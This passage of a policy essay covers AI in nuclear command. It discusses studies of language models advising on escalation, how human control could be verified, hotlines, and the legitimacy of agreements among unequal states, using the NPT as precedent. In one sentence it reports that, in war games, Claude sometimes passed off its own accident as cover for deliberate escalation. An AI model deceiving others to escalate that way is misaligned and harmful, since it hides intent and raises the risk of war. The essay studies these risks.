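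Payne counted whole games, each with roughly 30 choices, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, so their results don't show that models become about fifty times safer when they advise. If a player had a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon at each of 30 choices, nearly half of all games would include nuclear use.

The advice often changed when a question was repeated, which is more troubling for decision support. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of these questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something milder in others. A President who asked the same question twice might therefore get quite different advice. But consistency does not guarantee restraint, because the most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also recommended nuclear use most often.

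The models' recommendations also varied by country. On average, they recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and some threaten early use. They did not ask human experts the same questions, and their multiple-choice format left out options such as asking for more information. It is still unknown whether an officer would act on any of this advice.

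### Why software is harder to inspect than missiles

Even if states agreed on a definition of human control, inspectors would need something they could observe to verify it. Under New START, American and Russian inspectors could count missiles and launchers, which are large and slow to build. But a military can copy a program in minutes, run it on an ordinary server and replace it after the inspectors leave. Full access to the program might not be enough either, because it is hard to tell how a trained model produces its outputs.

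Human control also depends partly on procedure, which is not in the code. The same program has an advisory role if officers have to check its warning against another source, but comes close to making the decision if they routinely pass the warning on. To check which is happening, an inspector would have to watch the officers during an alert, which no government is likely to allow.

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspection has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that a rival can exploit what it learns. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, governments may go on arming even though a limit would save them all money. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the Cold War, in the rivalry between the great powers before the Second World War, and in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War.

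Under New START, the host country could cover its warheads during inspections, so inspectors could count them without seeing their design. An equivalent for an AI early-warning model is hard to think of, because testing the model for false alarms would reveal which signals an enemy should fake or hide.

Inspectors could use cryptography to check that nobody had changed a program. They would record its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the whole file, and later compare it with the fingerprint of the installed program. This would not show what the program does, or whether another one is running on a server that the inspectors never saw.

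### Keeping software away from the launch system

A physical gap between software and weapons would be the easiest to inspect. A launch circuit could require two officers to turn their keys, with no link that let a computer complete it. Inspectors could examine the switch without seeing any code. A stronger version would store warheads apart from their missiles, so that people would need time to join them. India may be moving in the opposite direction, since Su and colleagues report that its new sealed missile canisters allow warheads to stay attached.

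A visit would show that the gap existed at one site on one day. It could not rule out another route to launch elsewhere, and inspectors could not visit a submarine on patrol. Separation would also not prevent a launch based on a false alarm that people believed, because the officers would still turn their keys when ordered. It enforces only the narrow definition of human control. That would still be useful if it assured other countries that no machine could launch on its own, but Russia would first have to decide what to disclose about its semi-automatic Perimeter system.

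### Agreeing how to test

Governments could agree on testing methods and keep the results secret, which would avoid much of the dilemma that Coe and Vaynman describe. Jensen and colleagues recommend asking each question repeatedly, shuffling the answers, changing the country, and checking whether the listed options leave out what the model would advise. Payne's results are a good reason to add deadlines to the tests. The West Point experiment suggests also testing the officers, by giving them wrong advice in exercises and recording how often they follow it.

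Such tests would show how one version of a system and the people using it handled invented cases, but not how either would perform in a nuclear attack. Jensen and colleagues also warn that a system with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the basic model. If the results were secret, each government would have to take the other's word that it had run the tests at all. A shared method would still be useful because it would help military buyers know what to look for.

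### Notification and hotlines

Confidence-building measures are less demanding. A government might notify its rival before an exercise with autonomous cyber tools, or after a fault that the rival could mistake for an attack. The War on the Rocks article reviews Cold War precedents for such measures. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on ways to prevent incidents at sea, and in 1987 they set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to exchange messages. The centres' work expanded in 2013 to cover cyber incidents.

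A notification shows only what a government chose to report. But once notifications are routine, a missing or unusual one can be an early warning. However, governments can stop sending them whenever they like, and often do when relations are at their worst. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military openness.

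A hotline is for the minutes after something has gone wrong. The one Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 helped them avoid misunderstandings during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. Jiang wants a dedicated US–China military line for AI incidents, because one side's automated cyber defence might react to suspicious activity and the other side might mistake the reaction for an attack. Experience with the existing military line is discouraging. Chinese officials refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023, according to Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited in The Straits Times. She thinks nobody in the Chinese system wants to answer until the leadership has settled on a response, which can take days.

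Even if someone answers a hotline call, the caller can't prove that an attack was an accident, because a government that had attacked on purpose could say the same thing. In Payne's war games, only the side that had an accident knew it was one, and Claude sometimes treated its own accident as cover for a deliberate escalation. A caller would be more convincing if the other side could see something change during the call, such as an intrusion stopping.

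### Cyberattacks on nuclear command

The proposals that Melanie Sisson and Jiang published in September 2026 would also limit what governments do to each other's systems. Sisson argues that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare to his red line against autonomous attacks on nuclear command. Neither rule would stop a person from ordering an attack on nuclear command.

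These rules have an advantage over promises about early warning, because each country can look for violations in its own networks without asking to see anyone else's. But the intruder's code might not reveal which country was responsible, and it is even less likely to reveal whether a person approved the operation, as Sisson's rule requires.

A complete ban on cyberattacks against nuclear command would be easier to check, because nobody would need to determine who or what started an attack, but much harder to negotiate. The United States would have to give up some of the left-of-launch operations that Russia and China complain about, and the parties would have to specify whether the ban covered spying. An intruder collecting intelligence may use the same access as one preparing an attack. Su and colleagues note that Chinese and American experts have also worried about a third party breaking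 in to provoke a conflict between them.

The human-authority rule would probably have most of its effect inside each military. Commanders would have to keep autonomous cyber tools away from the other side's nuclear networks, or build in a stop that only a person could lift. If a tool got in anyway, the government responsible would find it easier to admit a malfunction quickly, because it would already have agreed that no machine had the authority to enter those networks. The other side would still have to decide whether to believe the admission.

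## What makes an agreement between unequal parties legitimate?

Nobody could inspect most of what a rule on AI in nuclear command would cover, and the rule would not be legally binding if it were a political declaration. Governments would follow it only if it suited them or if they thought they ought to. Whether they thought they ought to would depend on the rule's legitimacy, which is hard to establish between such unequal parties.

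In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane distinguish two senses of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it does. A rule written by three great powers could deserve support and still not get it from the other 190 members of the United Nations.

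Legitimacy is less demanding than justice. Governments disagree deeply about what justice requires, including whether anyone may keep nuclear weapons, so they would never support a common rule if each held out for one it considered fully just. But a government that considers a rule legitimate has a reason beyond self-interest to follow it, even if it dislikes the content, much as a club member who agreed to the club's rules has a reason to follow even the ones they find silly.

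### Consent by states

On the traditional view, a rule is legitimate if states agreed to it through the proper legal steps. In *Fairness in International Law and Institutions*, the international lawyer Thomas Franck traces this view to the idea of a social contract, in which free and equal states each give up some freedom in exchange for the others doing the same. He treats consent as historically necessary but not always sufficient. Consent cannot explain why promises are binding, because that rule cannot itself rest on a promise.

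Buchanan and Keohane object that state consent cannot by itself make an institution legitimate, because many governments violate their own citizens' rights and so have no legitimacy to pass on. Requiring every state's consent could be defended as a way to protect weak states from strong ones, but Buchanan and Keohane answer that it would also give every tyranny a veto, and that weak states generally have more to fear from powerful states acting outside institutions than from powerful states dominating them. They propose presuming that an institution is illegitimate unless democracies that respect rights continue to consent to it.

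This compromise works poorly for nuclear weapons. Russia and China would not count as rights-respecting democracies, but a rule that excluded them would leave much of the danger in place. The rule needs their consent to work, whether or not that consent helps make the rule legitimate.

### Who takes part and what the rule achieves

In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1998) distinguishes two kinds of legitimacy, starting from Abraham Lincoln's phrases "government by the people" and "government for the people". A decision has input legitimacy if it comes from the preferences of the people it binds. It has output legitimacy if it serves their common interest, especially by solving problems they could not solve separately.

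Input can be provided through unanimous agreement or majority voting. If everyone has to agree, nobody who agreed can complain of being wronged, but parties with conflicting interests may never decide anything. Majority voting produces decisions, but the minority has good reason to accept them only if it trusts the majority to care about its welfare. Scharpf thinks this trust depends on a shared identity, which the world's states mostly lack. For example, none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for resolution 80/23, so they could say that the majority had not taken their security seriously.

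Public argument can partly make up for the lack of trust. Scharpf describes deliberation as a bridge between input and output, because people who have to defend their proposals in public are more likely to reach reasonable results. Mexico's consultations did this to a small extent when they won over Switzerland.

Output legitimacy could justify an agreement among very few states if it made nuclear war less likely. But success would be very hard to observe, because a year without a nuclear war looks the same whether or not the agreement prevented one. The governments that wrote the agreement would also have the best information about whether it worked. Outsiders would have to rely on visible intermediate results, such as a published change in doctrine. Scharpf also includes safeguards against the abuse of power in output legitimacy, so by his standard, good results from an unchecked group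 of great powers would not be enough.

### Buchanan and Keohane's criteria

Buchanan and Keohane propose three tests for bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO):

- Minimal moral acceptability: the institution does not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating basic human rights.
- Comparative benefit: it provides something that states could not get without it, and no feasible alternative would do much better.
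- Institutional integrity: it broadly follows its own procedures and pursues its stated goals. They cite research showing that the International Monetary Fund failed to do so in the 1990s, when it relaxed its lending conditions for countries with powerful patrons.

An institution has a stronger claim to legitimacy the more of these tests it passes and the more fully it passes them. An institution that fails one may still be legitimate if the alternative is bad enough and the institution can correct the fault.

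Buchanan and Keohane add a requirement of openness because outsiders often cannot tell whether an institution meets the others. The institution must release enough information for outsiders to judge it, and must let them challenge both its goals and the choice of whom it answers to. Being accountable to someone is not enough, since the World Bank was highly accountable, but to its largest donors. If an institution persistently withholds information, outsiders may presume the worst, as a buyer would if a used car's seller refused to let a mechanic inspect it.

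In nuclear command, however, a government can have a good reason to refuse to disclose information. Buchanan and Keohane accept that openness can do harm, and call for a "very strong but rebuttable presumption" in its favour. That presumption allows some secrecy. A government has good grounds for hiding how its warning software works, but much weaker grounds for hiding which decisions it reserves for people or why it rejected another country's proposal.

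Their standard also assumes there is an institution to judge. A declaration like the one from Shenzhen has no staff or complaints procedure. Outsiders can ask whether it does any good, but they have nobody to hold to account except the governments that signed it.

### Why states follow rules that nobody enforces

"The surprising thing about international law is that nations ever obey its strictures," wrote Franck (1988), in *Legitimacy in the International System*. His explanation is that a rule pulls states towards compliance when they believe that it was made and applied by "right process". In the later book he gives four properties that strengthen this belief:

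1. Determinacy: the text makes clear what it requires.
2. Symbolic validation: ritual, age or pedigree marks the rule as authoritative, as blue helmets do for lightly armed UN peacekeepers.
3. Coherence: the rule treats like cases alike and fits in with other rules.
4. Adherence: states made it under the accepted rules for making rules.

Franck illustrates determinacy with the law of the sea. A 1958 convention let a coastal state claim the seabed to a depth of 200 metres, or further out wherever it could exploit the resources, so the limit moved with drilling technology. The 1982 convention set distances and geological tests instead. A promise of "human control" with no definition resembles the 1958 text. Franck grants that a vague rule adapts more easily to new technology, but it also makes evasion easier to defend.

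Buchanan and Keohane object that Franck doesn't separate the belief that a rule is legitimate from the fact that it is. The distinction matters for moral judgement, since propaganda could make a bad rule seem legitimate, but it matters less for predicting whether governments will comply, which is what Franck mainly wants to explain.

Franck uses Nicaragua's case against the United States in the 1980s to answer another objection, that states simply comply when it suits them. The United States had reserved the right to keep "domestic" matters away from the International Court of Justice, and to decide for itself which matters were domestic. Its lawyers never invoked this reservation, apparently because nobody wanted to tell the judges that mining Nicaragua's harbours was a domestic affair. The clear wording limited what the lawyers argued, but it had much less effect on the government, which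 walked out after losing on jurisdiction, lost on the merits in 1986, and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

### A say for everyone affected

Many political theorists hold that everyone a decision affects should have a say in it. In Scharpf's example of how this can fail, Germany's central bank could raise unemployment in France when it set interest rates, but French voters had no control over the bank. States without nuclear weapons object on the same grounds that they could suffer fallout and famine from a war they did not choose.

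The principle would be unworkable if taken literally, because almost every important decision affects almost everyone to some degree. Buchanan and Keohane add that the world has no common political community or institutions in which everyone could have an equal say, and many governments would speak for people they do not represent. Giving each state one vote does not solve this, because Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would count the same as India.

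A more modest version survives these objections. Buchanan and Keohane want information and public reasons to be available worldwide so that outsiders can challenge a decision, but they do not require everyone affected to take part. For AI in nuclear command, this would mean that other states learn what the nuclear powers propose and why, and have time to respond before the text is final, but do not get a veto. Their claim to be heard is stronger here than in most fields because their survival is at stake.

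### Which inequalities taint consent?

Consent does little to make an agreement legitimate if refusing would be ruinous. Buchanan and Keohane argue that a weak country's membership in the WTO is "hardly voluntary", because staying out would harm it so much. The table shows how this idea applies to the inequalities at issue.

| Unequal parties | What the stronger side controls | Effect on consent |
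|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-armed states and the rest | The weapons and the talks about them | Slight; the main problem is exclusion |
| Leaders in AI and the rest | Models, chips and testing expertise | Some, if refusal would cost a state the access it already has |
| Patron and ally | Military protection | Serious, if the ally fears losing protection |
| Government and developer | Contracts, exclusion and legal compulsion | Serious for contracts and advice; developers do not sign treaties |
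| Those with secret information and those without | Knowledge of what the systems do | Serious, even between great powers |

The best-known inequality, between nuclear-armed states and the rest, does little to make consent less valid. Mexico and Indonesia were not pressured into accepting the Lima statement, since they were never asked to accept it. Their complaint is that others made a decision about their safety without them, and this would be just as true if neither the United States nor China had been under any pressure in their talks.

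Allies have to take a position, and their protection may depend on which one they take. A dependent ally may stay silent even when no one has threatened it, as the NATO countries that abstained on resolution 80/23 perhaps did. Australia is also a dependent ally but voted in favour, so dependence doesn't always determine how an ally votes.

Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, argues that what counts as legitimate depends on wider norms and on the communities that must accept an institution's authority. By that reasoning, an AI developer's support cannot replace a government's, because the people at risk from a nuclear war never chose the developer to represent them. Developers can still contribute knowledge, but after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, foreign negotiators would have reason to wonder whether an American developer's advice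 on military AI was freely given.

Secrecy is the hardest problem to remedy. If a government accepts that another country's warning system is under human control without knowing how the system works, it is relying on a description it cannot check. More bargaining power would not help much, since even China cannot see inside American systems. The law of treaties lets a state escape an agreement it made because of fraud, but keeping a military secret is not fraud.

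### Hard bargaining and coercion

Treaty law sets the limit on pressure at the threat or use of force. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, reproduced by the Asian–African Legal Consultative Organization (AALCO), voids any treaty obtained by either in violation of the UN Charter. In the standard example, which predates the Charter, Hitler threatened in March 1939 to bomb Prague unless the Czechoslovak president signed away his country's independence.

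Many newly independent states wanted Article 52 to cover economic and political pressure too. Sierra Leone's delegate, in a record published by AALCO, said that one-sided "gin-bottle" agreements still bound some former colonies. Western governments feared that under such a broad rule, any state that regretted a treaty could claim to have signed it under pressure. The 1969 conference left the article as it was and adopted the United Nations' *Declaration on the Prohibition of Military, Political or Economic Coercion* as part of its Final Act, which condemns such coercion but does not make the resulting treaties void. The United Nations' *Declaration on Principles of International Law Concerning Friendly Relations* (1970) recalled a duty to refrain from economic and political coercion against a state's independence, again without changing Article 52.

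A treaty can be valid even if one side had little choice. One test of whether the pressure was fair is whether a state that refused would lose something it was already entitled to. Suppose a nuclear power offers missile-warning data to every country that signs. A country that refuses is no worse off than before, so this is hard bargaining. Suppose instead that the nuclear power threatens to abandon an ally it has a treaty duty to defend unless the ally signs. The ally's signature would be poor evidence of what it thinks of the treaty's terms, but the treaty would still be valid under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, because the threat was not one of force.

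Nuclear weapons make it harder to decide what counts as coercion because their owners could always use them. If possession alone counted, every treaty between a nuclear-armed state and a weaker one would be void. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties avoids this result by voiding a treaty only if the unlawful threat or use of force procured it. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that whether a policy of deterrence is an unlawful threat depends on whether the use of force it envisages would be unlawful.

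### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT shows how an unequal agreement fares over time. Most of its members agreed to forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they kept a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all parties, including the five recognised nuclear powers, undertook to negotiate "in good faith" on disarmament. The IAEA is also unequal by design. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that 13 of the 35 seats on its board go to states with advanced nuclear technology, while the General Conference elects the other 22.

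About 190 states have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is impressive for a treaty that lets five countries have nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other members. South Africa joined in 1991 after dismantling its few bombs, and China and France stayed out until 1992. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

States' reasons for joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty are harder to determine. A country that gives up nuclear weapons benefits if its neighbours do too, whatever it thinks of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. Wasil and colleagues describe the International Atomic Energy Agency's help with peaceful nuclear technology as an incentive to take part. American protection made the choice easier for allies such as Germany and Japan, and American pressure discouraged Taiwan and South Korea from building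 their own weapons.

Backovsky and Bryson, in *Going Nuclear?*, credit a combination of American leadership and a legitimate global institution. Their main example of the agency's independence is from 2003, when its director general contradicted the United States by telling the Security Council that his inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. The example supports their point, but it also shows the limits of legitimacy, because the United States invaded anyway.

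### The extension of 1995

The NPT originally had a 25-year term, after which a majority of its parties would decide how long to extend it. This gave states without nuclear weapons some leverage, and in 1995 Indonesia and several others proposed renewing the treaty for further fixed periods. The United States and its allies lobbied for an indefinite extension and got it without a vote, once a majority clearly supported it.

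In return, the other states obtained stronger reviews every five years, a list of disarmament goals including a nuclear test ban, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The test-ban treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has never come into force, and the Middle East zone does not exist. The review conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 ended without an agreed document. The weaker parties had given up their best chance to renegotiate the bargain in exchange for promises they could not enforce.

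### India's charge and the disarmament dispute

India objects that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty discriminates, and Indian officials have called the result "nuclear apartheid". The treaty recognises a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it tested a nuclear device before 1967. China qualified because it tested in 1964, but India did not test until 1974.

Franck's idea of coherence allows rules to treat states differently if there is a principled reason. Trade rules, for instance, let rich countries give special access to poor ones. The drafters of the NPT had a reason for a cut-off date, since leaving the category of nuclear-weapon states open would have rewarded each new country that built a bomb. That justifies having a date, but not a permanent privilege for the five states that met it. If the five had nearly disarmed by now, India's charge would be much weaker. The charge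 became more complicated in 2008, when the main nuclear suppliers exempted India from their ban on trade with countries that did not accept full inspections. Some NPT members then asked why they had accepted limits that a non-member could avoid.

The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty say they have kept their disarmament promise, because they undertook to negotiate, not to disarm by a certain date. They can point to a fall in the world's warheads from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. Critics answer that all five are still modernising their forces. In a non-binding advisory opinion in 1996, the International Court of Justice unanimously found a duty to pursue disarmament negotiations and bring them to a conclusion. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, sued all nine nuclear-armed states in 2014. Only the cases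 against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead, and the court dismissed them in 2016 without ruling on disarmament. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it.

Frustration with this record led many states to negotiate the TPNW, which they adopted with 122 votes in favour. No state has left the NPT to join it. The TPNW's supporters want a stricter rule alongside the NPT, which suggests that they still value the older treaty but reject the privilege it gives the five nuclear-weapon states.

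### How far the precedent reaches

The NPT is an unequal agreement that has lasted more than half a century and kept nearly all of its members, but its survival does not prove that they think it fair. Many stay because leaving would alarm their neighbours and bring sanctions, and the states that objected most strongly to the unequal terms, such as India, are not members. The treaty's record suggests that members will tolerate inequality for a long time if they get a real benefit, and that they become resentful when the stronger side's promises have no deadline.

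The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is an imperfect precedent for a rule on AI in nuclear command because it mainly restrains states without nuclear weapons and cannot work unless they cooperate. The AI rule would restrain only the states that have the weapons, so it could make everyone safer even if no other state endorsed it. States without nuclear weapons would still have grounds to object if the nuclear powers cited the rule as proof that they can be trusted with nuclear weapons indefinitely, or as a reason to refuse a stronger rule. Their acceptance would become essential if the rule extended to conventional AI weapons, which they can acquire too.

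### Four questions to ask of any proposal

These criteria combine the standards above. A proposal does not have to meet all of them fully, but a serious failure on one needs a strong justification based on the others.

1. Participation: could the states at risk influence the text before it was final, and could those asked to sign refuse without losing something they were already entitled to? A chance to comment after the signing ceremony would not count.
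2. Benefit to outsiders: would the agreement make people in other countries safer than they would be without it, and is there a feasible alternative that would protect them much better? An agreement that lowered the risk between its parties by moving it elsewhere would fail.
3. Accountability: can anyone outside the group find out whether the parties are keeping their promises, and would breaking them have a cost? The cost might be only embarrassment, but even that requires a promise clear enough for others to recognise a breach.
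4. Openness to revision: can states that object to the terms, including outsiders, have them reconsidered at a known date? The NPT does badly here, because since 1995 it has had no expiry date, and any of the five can block an amendment.

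## How legitimate would each possible agreement be?

None of the likely designs does well on all four criteria: participation, benefit to outsiders, accountability and openness to revision. The governments that could reduce the danger soonest are the least willing to let others help write the rules, and the forum that admits everyone has no control over the weapons. The table shows how each design does in the form it would probably take without extra safeguards for outsiders.

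| Design | Participation | Benefit to outsiders | Accountability | Openness to revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement by the United States, China and Russia | Poor | Potentially large | Poor | Easy for the three, closed to others |
| P5 rules reported to NPT members | Limited, since others see finished rules | Potentially large | Fair | Fair, with a review every five years |
| General Assembly process and treaty | Good | Small unless nuclear-armed states join | Good, but only for states that join | Good |
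| Developers consulted or bound | Depends on the governments involved | Better-informed rules | Fair if reports are public | Depends on the governments involved |

Companies cannot sign treaties, so governments would have to combine a role for developers with one of the other designs.

### A statement by the United States, China and Russia

The three governments could add the Lima sentence to their Shenzhen declaration, so that Russia would also accept human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Together they own more than nine in ten of the world's nuclear warheads, and nobody else can change how their officers handle a warning. Trump made a general version of this argument in Shenzhen when, according to The American Conservative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin End Summit With ‘Joint Declaration of Peace’*, he called the three leaders "uniquely positioned" to discuss reducing the number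 of nuclear weapons and described their cooperation as a "special responsibility".

The argument is fairly strong for this rule, which would limit only the three governments that wrote it. Mexico's lack of consent would therefore matter less than it would in a trade agreement.

Critics of the summit complained that the powerful were writing their own rules. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that the summit unnerved smaller countries, which feared that the three leaders would disregard their interests. It quotes Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank: "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer." A later version in The Korea Times adds a comment from German chancellor Friedrich Merz that "a Yalta format will not bring peace". He was comparing the Shenzhen summit to the 1945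 conference at which Soviet, American and British leaders helped shape postwar Europe. Putin answered that Yalta had only "codified the existing reality".

Merz was talking about Ukraine rather than AI, and Eyal about the declaration's defence of state officials against international courts. That clause protects the three leaders from other people's rules, whereas a promise about AI would restrain them. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, writes that the leaders agree on little except that "none of them should answer to anyone", a complaint that applies better to AI. They could promise human control over the launch decision, leave out early warning, and tell everyone else that the matter was settled. Outsiders would also have no way to complain about a breach.

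Defenders can reply that a narrow promise is better than none. They are right unless it displaces a better one, and no better one that includes Russia is available now.

An agreement could also harm countries that had no part in it. The United States and China might agree to keep autonomous cyber tools out of each other's nuclear networks but go on using them against North Korea's or Pakistan's. If this caused a false alarm in Pakistan, it would endanger India first.

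The Shenzhen declaration's passage on courts calls "the principle of state consent" paramount. If the three powers apply that principle consistently, a joint statement by them on AI would bind only themselves. It could be legitimate as a promise by three governments, but they could not fairly present it as the standard for the other six nuclear-armed states.

### A council led by the United States and China

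*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious version of rule by the strongest. This draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival, would halt work on AI that is much smarter than people. It is not about nuclear weapons, but it is an example of drafters deliberately giving the strongest states control.

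An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Governments would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of the estimated number used to train DeepSeek's R1. They would also ban groups of more than 16 advanced AI chips outside monitored facilities.

Scher and colleagues defend the council by arguing that it "reflects the underlying geopolitical realities". They also want few parties to have a say in amendments, so that the agreement can change quickly. They expect most countries to join once they understand the risks, and would offer others security and access to AI infrastructure as an incentive. If that failed, the coalition could use economic sanctions.

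Sanctions are harder to defend than withheld benefits, because they may take away trade a country was already entitled to. Scher and colleagues answer that a halt fails if even one capable country keeps going. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and someone who accepts both the estimate and the need for a halt might accept the sanctions too. Someone who thinks the chance is tiny would see two powers forcing the rest of the world to give up a valuable technology.

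This justification does not extend to nuclear command, where the three powers could limit their own launch systems without pressuring anyone else. The draft treaty would require much more of other countries than a three-power statement would, yet give them little control over later changes.

Negotiators on nuclear command could still borrow the idea of a small founding group that grows. The draft lets the council expand "as appropriate and necessary", which apparently leaves the decision to its existing members. A fairer version would state in advance what a country must do to get a seat.

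### Rules by the five, reported to the rest of the NPT

Under this design, the P5 would agree on common rules and report regularly to the other NPT members on how they apply them. A European Leadership Network study supported by the US State Department suggests that the rules could include a halt on the riskiest AI models until governments agree on a framework for judging the risks. For less risky models, officials would discuss keeping nuclear systems under human control, while unofficial experts would work on practical ways to ensure it.

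The main advantage over a three-power statement is reporting. The five have already promised the other members that they will pursue disarmament, so those members have standing to ask questions. The five also set a precedent in 2014, when each submitted a national report under common headings. If a government reports every few years, others can also compare each report with the last.

Many NPT members may not believe the reports. In October 2026 the First Committee adopted a Japanese-led resolution that mentioned the failure of the NPT review conference in May. It called on the nuclear-weapon states to "fully implement their obligations" to negotiate on disarmament, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*. It passed by 150 votes to 7, with 25 abstentions. China and Russia voted against it, and the United States and France abstained. These four governments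 may have disliked other parts of the text, but countries that doubt their promise to negotiate on disarmament have little reason to trust them on a new agreement.

However, reports don't depend on consensus, so each of the five could submit one even if the next review conference collapsed. Members could compare the reports in public, which would at least expose vague answers and missing reports.

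The design is weaker on participation, because other members would probably see the rules only after the five had agreed on them. The five could correct this by circulating a draft at a preparatory meeting for a review conference and replying to comments before finishing the text.

The other four nuclear-armed states would still be outside the agreement. Sending the same reports to the UN Secretary-General would help, because India or Pakistan could then submit its own report without accepting a treaty that treats it as a lesser nuclear power.

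### A General Assembly process leading to a treaty

A majority of the General Assembly could open negotiations that every member may attend. Many governments have had no such opportunity on AI. The seven rich countries of the G7 took part in all the prominent AI governance efforts reviewed by a UN advisory body, while more than 100 countries took part in none (cited in Chesterman, 2025, *Silicon Sovereigns*).

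There is also evidence that many states want nuclear weapons kept under human control. AP reported that the TPNW's 75 parties ended their first review conference on 4 December 2026 by calling on nuclear-armed states to ensure this. Another 26 signatories and 46 observers attended. Mexico has also kept pressing the subject. One of its UN diplomats, Braulio Fausto, spoke about it at the 2026 Nuclear Ban Forum, according to *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026).

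The majority that voted for resolution 80/23 represents a different share of the world depending on whether one counts governments or people. The table uses rounded population estimates for 2025 and assumes that the same 44 governments abstained in December as in the committee vote.

| Vote on resolution 80/23 | Governments | Share of the 193 members | People | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
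| For | 118 | 61% | At most 3.6 billion | At most 44% |
| Against | 9 | 5% | 0.7 billion | 9% |
| Abstained | 44 | 23% | 3.9 billion | 47% |

The figure of 3.6 billion is the world's population of 8.2 billion minus the populations of the states that opposed the resolution or abstained, so it includes the populations of the 22 members that did not vote. If those 22 had 200 million people in total, the supporters' share would fall to about 42%.

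A clear majority of governments voted yes, but they represented a minority of the world's people. China and India account for most of this difference because they have about 35% of the world's population. If both had voted yes, the share of people represented by supporters would have risen to as much as 79%.

Counting governments measures formal support among legally equal states. It shows how widely the request is shared across regions and alliances but ignores population. Counting people accounts for population but does not measure what those people want. China's 1.4 billion people were not asked about nuclear command and do not choose their government in competitive national elections. Even in democracies, very few people vote based on a UN resolution.

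A third count is more relevant to the complaint about exclusion. Around 4.4 billion people live outside the nine nuclear-armed states, and up to 82% of them live in countries that voted yes. The resolution's supporters can therefore claim to speak for most people whose governments have no nuclear weapons, but not for most of humanity.

None of these counts would make a nuclear-armed state comply. All nine boycotted the TPNW conference, and they would probably stay away from a new treaty on AI too. Mennesson and Harjani think trying to constrain them directly would be unrealistic. Including opponents can also weaken an agreement. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with an agreement to keep talking but no firm commitment, after Russian opposition weakened the outcome.

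The Assembly also cannot count on a large majority whenever AI comes up. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported that on 25 November a committee approved a draft on governing non-military AI by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The supporters made up only 41% of the UN's members. The United States and the European Union had objected. Russia proposed the draft, with Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea as co-authors, according to CNews, a Russian technology site, so Western governments may have distrusted the sponsor as much as the text.

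A treaty without the nuclear-armed states could have some practical effect, because other countries host parts of those states' systems. Greenland, a Danish territory, has an American early-warning radar, and Canada helps run NORAD. If such countries joined, they could require human supervision of any AI used at sites on their soil. But Canada and Denmark both abstained on Mexico's much milder text, so they are very unlikely to join.

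The Assembly is better placed to produce a broad political declaration than a treaty. Japan's text on nuclear weapons won 150 votes in October, many more than Mexico's did. A declaration would not directly restrain anyone, but it would make it harder for the nuclear powers to present their own rules as universal.

### Should developers have a say?

The first argument for leaving companies out is that voters can remove a government that misuses its weapons, but not a chief executive. Boston Global Forum's *AI Companies and the State* (2026), an opinion piece by an American think tank, argues that companies should be free to innovate but should not have "private sovereignty" over national security. It warns that private control would make it less clear who is responsible in a crisis, when a government needs prompt cooperation.

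The piece's proposed contracts would limit how the state uses a model and would include audits, incident reports and enforceable remedies. For a remedy to be enforceable, someone other than the government must be able to rule that the government broke the terms. The think tank also proposes independent oversight, but only "where feasible", and it is less likely to be feasible in nuclear command than almost anywhere else.

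Elections support a government's authority over its own suppliers, but they do much less to justify its authority over foreigners. American voters can hold a president responsible for how the Pentagon uses AI, while people in Kazakhstan or Kiribati would share the danger without having a vote. Elections therefore give the US government grounds to overrule OpenAI, but no special right to write rules for other countries.

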